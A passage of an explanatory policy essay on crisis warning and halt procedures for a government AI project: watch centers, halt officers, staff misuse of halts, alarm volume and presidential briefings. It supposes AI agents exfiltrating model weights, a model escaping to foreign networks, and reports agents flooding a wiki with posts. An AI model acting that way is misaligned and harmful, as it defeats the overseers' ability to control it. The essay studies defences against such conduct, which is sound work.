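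Each secure room on an isolated network needs a fixed telephone on a separate line, because these rooms usually ban mobile phones and a computer with no outside connection can't send a message to the watch center. Isolation also means that someone has to be on site to carry out a halt. OpenAI's Control Room can stop jobs across the company's research infrastructure, but this requires a connection that would end a data center's isolation. An isolated center could have its own halt officer, who takes orders by phone and stops the machines by hand. This takes longer than 35 seconds, though an isolated model should also have fewer ways to do damage quickly.

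### Misuse by staff

If any employee could halt training immediately, one who opposed the project or worked for a foreign government could do so repeatedly while claiming to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker rule, under which staff could only request a halt and the compliance or risk monitoring team would have to review the request quickly. Her choice between the two rules depends on how fast a loss of control could develop. She considers it speculative that an AI could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes, but nobody has thoroughly ruled it out, so the most cautious policy is to let everyone halt training immediately.

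The risk of theft supports the same choice, whether or not AI can improve itself. During a ten-minute review, an agent on a ten-gigabit-per-second line could send out 750 gigabytes, or three-quarters of the model in the example.

The damage from false halts is also limited. A one-hour halt of the example training run costs $200,000 in idle chips and about $100,000 in lost work. A saboteur who did this every day for a month would cost the project $9 million, but would have to give a name and a reason each time. After two unfounded halts by the same person, the center could require a second employee to confirm any further halt that person requests, while still taking their calls.

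A saboteur who prevents a halt could do much more harm. The point of contact in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is a weakness here, because a halt that has to go through one person can fail if that person is dishonest, asleep or unreachable. The halt officer needs a deputy in another building who can act on the same request.

### Leaders who ignore or punish warnings

A director under pressure to beat China may not want to hear that the model is dangerous. Because the list of recipients is fixed, the director can't keep the message from the White House and the Board. Each recipient also knows that the others have it, and the log records who acknowledged it and when, so no one can later claim they didn't know.

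Hastings-Woodhouse wants detailed plans for crises such as an attempt by people inside the project to seize power with its AI. The director could be one of those people, so the watch center should report to the Board, and the director should have no say over the center's budget or staff.

To protect callers, she would extend whistleblower law. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which could be very hard to prove about an AI system that hasn't yet harmed anyone. She points to a proposal that would require only a reasonable belief that speaking up made a catastrophe less likely. The technician who called about the backup would meet the proposed standard but might not meet the current one.

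If the President receives a clear warning and decides to continue anyway, a faster or more forceful warning won't help. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, Congress would give the Board legal authority over restarts, so the President would at least need its agreement to restart. But she would model Board appointments on those of nuclear regulators, whom the President nominates, so a determined President could look for members who agreed with him.

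### Too many calls

A rule that staff should call when in doubt will produce many false alarms. Suppose the project has 2,000 employees, and each makes one mistaken red call every five years. The center then gets 400 false alarms a year, or slightly more than one a day. At ten minutes each, they take about 67 hours a year, which the center's staff can easily manage. If the staff can explain 95 percent of them during the ten-minute check, the director gets 20 unnecessary calls a year, about one every two and a half weeks. This is annoying but probably tolerable. If they could explain only half, the director would get 200 unnecessary calls a year and would soon stop answering.

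Alarms from monitoring software are far more numerous and should go into a separate queue, where the engineer can decide which warrant a red message. Amber calls shouldn't ring the same phone as red ones either.

A real emergency could also overload the center. If a model misbehaves at ten laboratories at once, 50 people may call about it within a few minutes, and the next caller may have noticed an entirely different problem. The watch officer should ask each caller whether the report concerns the known incident and, if so, take only the new facts. If the center has enough phones, off-duty staff could come in to help answer them.

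### A President who can't judge the evidence

No recent President could have told from a network log whether a model was trying to escape. The President's advisers might not do much better, and the experts they asked might disagree with each other.

Junior staff can halt the system, so the first response doesn't need the President. Officials should send the President only decisions that a President alone can make, such as whether to warn a foreign government, and should explain them in a way that doesn't require understanding the log. The message might say that engineers have stopped the model, that a copy may be running on a network in Australia, and that officials want permission by 4 a.m. to tell the Australian government. It should add that the risk monitoring team puts the chance of a copy at between 30 and 60 percent, and that one of the team's four members thinks this is far too high.

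Hastings-Woodhouse keeps the risk monitoring team separate from the people who decide what to do, so the team's estimate can be fairly impartial. Chatham House would give AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal role as technical authorities in a crisis. An institute outside the project could offer a second opinion if its staff had clearances and someone was on duty at night.

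The choice of experts is contentious. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Board members who specifically understand catastrophic risks from AI, and says a record of machine learning publications is not enough. A skeptic could reply that this selects people who already believe in those risks and will therefore issue warnings more often. Including a few well-informed skeptics would make the Board's warnings more convincing when its members agreed.

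Preparation can also reduce how much people have to decide in the middle of the night. She recommends crisis plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the general American plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. They would cover a halt to the American project, a threat of war by another nuclear power, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights and an internal seizure of power. If the weights were stolen, the President would choose among options that lawyers and diplomats had studied months before.

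### Where the CRITIC comparison fails

CRITIC mainly carries news of what foreigners have done, so an intelligence officer who reports a North Korean attack isn't admitting a mistake and may earn some credit. Staff on an AI project would be reporting on their own project. The engineer who reports an escaped model may have written its safeguards, and the manager who receives the report may have approved them.

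Companies already face this conflict. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments in simulated crises had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share. It suggests using public funding and government contracts as leverage to obtain more.

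A government project would have no outside government to apply that leverage, and secrecy would keep most independent researchers away, so it would need another source of information about itself. The watch center could take calls from outsiders, such as the owner of a website that an agent had flooded with posts. The internal audit team could compare the center's log with network records every month and look for incidents that nobody had reported. Only the audit would reveal these missing warnings, and neither CRITIC nor OPREP-3 has a public equivalent of it.

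NSA has the right equipment and experience to carry these warnings, but it would also be less neutral than it is when carrying foreign intelligence. It might use the project's models or help secure them, in which case some warnings would be about its own work. A second carrier under a different agency would reduce this conflict and could serve as the backup route.

A project that learns of a danger posed by its own model can usually switch the model off, which gives it an advantage over the people who receive CRITICs. Nobody who read the *Pueblo* message could stop the North Korean patrol boats. The project loses that advantage once a copy of the model is running on someone else's computers. It then has to persuade the computers' owner, who may never have heard of the project, to act.
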